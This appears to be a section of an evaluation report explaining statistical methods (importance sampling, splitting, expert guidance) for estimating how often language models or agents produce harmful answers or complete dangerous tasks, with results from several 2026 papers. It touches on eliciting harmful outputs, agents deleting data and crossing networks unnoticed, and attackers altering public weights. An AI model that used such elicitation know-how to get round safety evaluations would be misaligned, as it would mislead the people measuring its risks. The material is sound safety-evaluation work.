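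The example works so well because the alteration makes every successful run exactly 200 times as likely, so all the weights are equal. A perfect alteration would produce only successes, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that nobody can build such an alteration without already knowing p.

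### A route that the altered model almost never takes

Now suppose there is a second way to complete the task, which the original model finds in 0.3% of runs. The true success rate is then 0.4%. The alteration happens to steer the model away from this route, so the altered version takes it only once in 100,000 runs.

The second route has a 99.8% chance of never appearing in 200 altered runs. If it doesn't, the evaluators see about 40 successes with equal weights and report a rate of 0.1% with a relative standard error of 14%, as before. They miss three-quarters of the risk and have no sign of this in their data.

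In the other 0.2% of evaluations, a run takes the second route. Its weight is 0.3% divided by 0.001%, or 300, and that one run raises the estimated success rate to about 150%. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare results that are far too high balance the common ones that are too low.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for the standard error that separates the two sources of uncertainty:

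$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{p}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right)$$

Here r is the altered model's success rate, and D measures how unevenly the alteration affects different kinds of success. With one route, D is zero and the formula gives 14%. With the second route, D is about 11,250 and the true standard error is about 17 times the success rate. But evaluators have to estimate D from the successes they have seen. If all of those took the first route, their estimate is zero.

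The usual check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as precise as the weighted ones. It would look perfect in this example. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high no matter how severely the altered model undersamples a route nobody has observed.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure. They set up two steering methods to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text above a strict toxicity threshold. They then applied a looser threshold to the same samples, which counted kinds of text that the methods had not aimed for. The true rate was 0.0044% under the strict threshold and 0.029% under the looser one, and both methods' estimates of the second rate were about 60% too low.

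Mixing in some ordinary runs limits how far a single run can distort the estimate. If one run in ten comes from the original model, and the weights take the mixture into account, no weight can exceed ten. A run by the second route would then raise the estimate to about 5%, which is too high but not absurd. The sample would still have a 94% chance of missing that route entirely. Counting successes in a large number of ordinary runs is a better check. If the true rate is 0.4%, 1,000 ordinary runs would produce about four successes, rather than the one implied by the steered estimate. Few evaluators of long tasks could do that many runs.

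### Why weights become unstable over long runs

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a run is a product with one factor for every token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t} \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{everything before it})}{Q(y_t \mid \text{everything before it})}$$

Small differences accumulate across tokens. Suppose the ratio at each token is typically about 5% above or below one, independently of the others. Under the usual approximation for a product of such ratios, the effective sample size is $e^{-0.0025L}$ times the actual number of samples, where L is the number of tokens.

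| Tokens the model writes | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|
| 50 | 88% |
| 500 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | about one in 70 billion |

If runs were 10,000 tokens long, a few extremely rare ones would account for nearly all the weight. Evaluators would almost never draw them, so a typical estimate would be far too low. Runs on AISI's networks can be far longer, although much of that text is what the model reads rather than writes.

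Text from the environment, such as the output of a command, does not change the weight, because its probability given the run so far is the same for both versions of the model and cancels. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula of this kind for conversations, where only the model's turns contribute ratios.

Angell and colleagues also reduce the instability by switching back to the original model after the first part of an answer. Every later token then has a ratio of one, so only the early tokens affect the weight. This suits requests that the model accepts or refuses in its opening words. A joint task may have several difficult points far apart, and steering at each one would add more varying ratios to the weight.

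To calculate any of these weights, evaluators need the probability that each version of the model gave to each token. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, and anyone running a model with public parameters can get them too. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies usually can't calculate the weights. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's internals to build the altered version.

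### Copying promising runs

Splitting avoids this problem because the original model makes every choice. The version that Liu and colleagues use, the weighted ensemble, comes from simulations of how proteins bind to each other. It has five steps:

1. Start n runs and give each one a weight of 1/n.
2. Let the original model continue every run to the next checkpoint, without changing the weights.
3. Sort the partial runs into groups by some measure of progress, and add up the weight in each group.
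4. Decide how many runs each group should have, for example an equal number. Fill each place with a copy of a run from that group, choosing runs in proportion to their weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the runs end, then add up the weights of those that succeeded.

In the earlier two-stage task with only the first route, suppose two of 100 runs pass the first stage. These two have a combined weight of 0.02, and the other 98 have 0.98. The evaluators make 50 copies in each group, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004 in the first group and 0.0196 in the second. About 5% of the first group then pass the second stage, which gives 2.5 successes on average. Their total weight is 0.001, which equals the true rate of 0.1%.

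For about the same work as 100 full runs, the chance of seeing at least one success rises from 10% to 80%, and the variance of the estimate falls more than ninefold. This assumes that all runs that pass the first stage have the same chance of passing the second. If only one in five of them leaves the model able to continue, there is a 64% chance that neither of the two runs does, and fifty copies would then all fail for the same reason.

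The estimate is unbiased because copying doesn't change the expected weight of any partial run. A run with 10% of its group's weight gets 10% of the copies on average, and the copies share the group's weight equally, so on average their total weight equals the run's original weight. This holds for any measure of progress, even a useless one, and for any number of copies per group, as long as every group that contains a run gets at least one.

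The variance does depend on the measure. A good measure groups runs with similar prospects, so it matters little which of them the evaluators copy. A poor one mixes promising runs with hopeless ones, so the evaluators may discard the few that would have succeeded.

Splitting has two advantages over the milestone method. The copies start from positions that the model reached itself, and runs that have not passed the first stage continue, so a success by another route still counts. With the second route from the earlier example, 100 runs with splitting would include such a success about 14% of the time, compared with 0.1% for 100 runs of the altered model. But direct sampling would find one 26% of the time, so moving effort to the expected route makes the unexpected one harder to find.

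*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, subset simulation, which sets a threshold for each level as it runs, so that about the best-scoring tenth of the samples survive. It then makes small random changes to the survivors, keeping only changes that leave the score above the threshold, until it has a full set again. The method breaks a rate of one in 100,000 into five levels of roughly one in ten. Wang and colleagues estimate that the process takes about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling would take ten million for an error of around 10%.

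### How much the 2026 methods saved

In work published in April, Angell and colleagues tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, using altered versions of the models that were more likely to comply. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the unaltered models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

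Importance sampling matched these direct estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Angell and colleagues compared the two methods only on requests that had produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so the agreement is established only down to a rate of about one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of about five in a trillion for the model Phi-4 on a single request, which is too low to confirm by counting.

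Angell and colleagues also had the same request reworded in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the model. The highest estimated rate among these versions was 0.15%. A very precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be almost no help in predicting what a user who tries a few phrasings would get.

In September, Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events whose rates they could check, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. At every position, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including those that aren't sampled. Adding up the probabilities that the target first appears at each position gives a precise rate, even for a one-in-a-billion event.

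The method trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in 100 million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare or rarer were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate. A true rate of one in 100 million could be estimated as low as one in 1.5 billion or as high as about one in seven million. That would be accurate enough for many decisions about risk.

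The tests most like a joint success required a ten-token output to contain three particular tokens, either in a set order or in any order. The table gives the number of samples needed for the estimate to be within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Event | True rate | Direct samples | Steered samples | Gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set order, most common | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
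| Set order, rarest | 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Any order, most common | 0.66% | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |
| Any order, rarest | 0.00037% | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

For the more common events, training took far more computation than it saved. The any-order events were harder because the altered model had to keep every possible order in the right proportion. The method's advantage was already much smaller for three tokens than for one, and three tokens in a short text are a very simple combination compared with a real joint task.

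In October, Liu and colleagues tested the weighted ensemble on the story-writing model and on harmful requests to two larger models. For one story prompt, the true rate of toxic text was about one in 80,000, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. The table compares three measures of progress.

| Measure of progress | Estimates of exactly zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
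| Random grouping | 91.2% | 0.18 times |
| Toxicity score of the text so far | 5.9% | 0.38 times |
| The model's internal activations early on, then the toxicity score | 2.9% | 2.16 times |

Direct sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time, so random grouping did worse than direct sampling. The score was also less efficient than direct sampling, even though it found successes much more often. Early in a story there may be no toxic words yet, and the score then can't distinguish a story that will become toxic from one that won't.

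The average of the best method's estimates was within 5% of the reference rate, but individual estimates typically varied by about 160% of the true rate. The reference rate came from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it could easily be wrong by a third. The calculation behind the efficiency figures gives about 0.5 and 0.6 for the two rival steering methods. There is reasonable evidence that the weighted ensemble helps, but a twofold gain is modest.

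The two remaining papers estimate risk over many possible inputs. Wang and colleagues, in June, assumed that a small share of a model's users are trying to make it break its rules, and estimated how often a turn of conversation leads to a violation. They built their measure of progress from the internal activations of a safety classifier, which requires labelled examples of violations. They report an average error of 2.6% when at least one user in 1,000 is hostile, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

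*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) estimates how often a random input makes one particular token the model's top choice, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. It applies splitting to the internal activations of models with one, two and four layers. The estimate is unbiased only if a fitted distribution matches the real activations, and the match is only approximate.

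Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on which errors matter most. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method had a lower error than an older one for two of the three models. The older method tended to overestimate, and it could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. Many evaluators would prefer that heavier penalty for a dangerous capability.

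### What a long agent task would need

None of the five papers tests an agent on a long task that requires several capabilities.

| Source | Event | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, flattering or invented answer to a given prompt | Single answers from models that do not reason at length first |
| Wang and colleagues | Violation in a turn of conversation | Conversations of up to five turns, and images of handwritten digits |
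| Parulekar and Liu | One token as the top prediction | Random inputs to models with up to four layers |
| Yang and colleagues | Particular tokens or profanity in an output | Outputs of up to 50 tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic story or harmful answer to a given prompt | One very small model and two with seven or eight billion parameters |

Yang and colleagues say their work is motivated by autonomous agents, and Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their formula to conversations and reasoning models. Neither paper tests these extensions. The large gains come from short text, where weights stay manageable and thousands of samples take little compute.

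Yang and colleagues used 38,400 samples to train each altered copy for the single-token events. If each sample were an agent run, training one copy would cost about $3.3 million, based on the $85 that AISI gives for a 100-million-token run of Claude Opus.

It is also hard to alter the model in a way that makes success more likely. Angell and colleagues use examples of harmful output to build their altered models and successes to tune them, but a task that has never succeeded provides no successes. Yang and colleagues instead train on a substitute signal, which only has to make the event more likely. They suggest that if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, evaluators could reward the delete command alone. Many altered runs would issue the command without the permissions, which wastes samples but does no other harm. A signal that leaves out some ways of succeeding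 is much worse, because it creates the missing-route problem.

Splitting looks more practical for agents because it needs no altered model and no token probabilities, but it needs an environment that evaluators can save and restart. When a model writes a story, the text so far is the whole state. When an agent attacks a simulated network, the state includes every machine, file, running program and log, and each copy of the run needs its own network. Evaluators can save and copy a simulation, but not an outside website or live service that the agent has used.

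The copies also have to behave differently from one another, since near-identical runs add little information.

The other requirement is a measure of progress that predicts success. On "The Last Ones", the number of completed steps is an obvious candidate, although a run at step 12 with a stolen administrator password may be more likely to succeed than one at step 14 without it. In a concurrent task, progress on one capability can be misleading. If an agent must cross a network unnoticed, the runs that get furthest may also leave the most traces. Copying them would spend the budget on runs that are about to fail, so the measure has to cover both capabilities.

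Evaluators could test this on a task where direct counting is possible. If a model completes a network in 5% of runs, a few hundred ordinary runs would give a usable reference rate.

### A human expert choosing each step

The DeepMind team that proposed the milestone method also proposed expert best-of-N, in which a person does the steering. At each step, the model generates N possible next actions. The evaluators remove duplicates and rank the rest by the probability the model assigns them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats until the task is finished.

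The team measured the expert's help in bits, a unit of information. Picking the action in position i costs

$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)\ \text{bits}$$

The formula gives position i a probability of $1/(i(i+1))$, and these probabilities add up to one over all positions. The first position therefore adds 1 bit to the total, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the tenth 6.8. Evaluators can multiply the probabilities for all the steps to get a success rate, so a total of 20 bits corresponds to $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

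That conversion does not work, and no other formula can turn bits into a success rate, because an easy task and a nearly impossible one can have the same score. Suppose a task has 20 easy steps, and the model does each correctly 99% of the time without help. The expert always picks the first action, so the total is 20 bits, at one bit per step. The implied success rate is one in a million, but the true rate is 82%. Another task might have a single hard step, where the first useful action is in position 1,000. That also takes about 20 bits, but an unaided model would almost always fail.

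The score can also make a hard step look easy. If the model is almost equally likely to take any of 100 actions, and the only useful one happens to rank first, the step scores 1 bit. That corresponds to a 50% chance in the formula, but the model would choose the action about 1% of the time. The score also depends on the expert, since another expert might pick a different action, and it has no confidence interval.

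To get something closer to a rate, testers could keep the duplicates and have the expert mark every useful candidate among the N at each step. The agent would carry out one of the marked candidates at random, and testers would multiply together the fractions marked at each step. If three of 50 are useful at one step and ten of 50 at the next, the product is 6% × 20%, or 1.2%. Over many repetitions, this product averages to the chance that an unaided run would take only steps the expert approves of. The estimate would still leave out runs that recover from a bad step or succeed in a way the expert didn't recognise, and producing it would take a great deal of the expert's time.

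Expert guidance also changes what the test measures. If a task requires both planning and technical skill, an expert who chooses every step does much of the planning for the model. A guided success is then closer to a success in the condition that tests technical skill alone than to a joint success.

### The probability of one written solution

If even expert guidance failed, the DeepMind team had a person write a complete solution as a last resort. They then multiplied the probabilities of the solution's tokens to get the probability that the model would produce exactly that text, given the same tool outputs.

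The probability that the model produces a particular written solution is a lower bound on its success rate, because that solution is one of the ways to succeed. The bound is usually far too low to be useful. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model always does each one correctly but has 100 equally likely ways of writing it. The model succeeds every time, but the probability of any one version of the full solution is 1 in $10^{20}$.

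The figure is smaller for longer solutions. If the model gives each token of a 500-token solution a 90% probability, the whole text has a probability of about one in $10^{23}$. A tiny figure is therefore not reassuring, because it may only mean that the person who wrote the solution worded it differently than the model would.

### What a steered success proves

Steering is better at finding a success than at estimating how often one happens. If a run succeeds under splitting, the original model can complete the task, because it made every choice in the run. A success from an altered model is weaker evidence, because although the original could in principle produce the same text, it practically never would if the run's weight is one in $10^{30}$. Either kind of success shows that the task is solvable in the test environment, which is useful to know after many failures.

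Dividing an unbiased estimate that is never negative by 20 also gives a 95% lower bound on the rate, because the estimate can be 20 or more times the true rate in at most 5% of repetitions. If it were that high more often, its average would exceed the true rate. In the two-route example, the estimate of 0.1% gives a lower bound of 0.005%, which is correct even though the evaluators missed the second route.

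No similar rule gives an upper bound, because an unbiased estimate can be far too low nearly all the time. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method that holds even if evaluators stop it early, but this too limits only how far the estimate can rise above the true rate. Steering can therefore put a lower bound on how common a capability is much more easily than an upper bound.

If an altered model is at least as likely as the original to produce each possible success, its overall success rate is at least as high as the original's. Seeing no successes in 200 attempts with the altered model would then put both rates below about 1.5%. But evaluators would find that condition very hard to verify, and 200 failed attempts with the original model would support the same bound without it.

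The relevant rate depends on what an attacker can change. In the worked example, the 0.1% rate applies to people who use the model as its developer provides it. If the model's weights are public and an attacker could make the same alteration, they would succeed in 20% of runs, and the reweighted rate would understate the danger.
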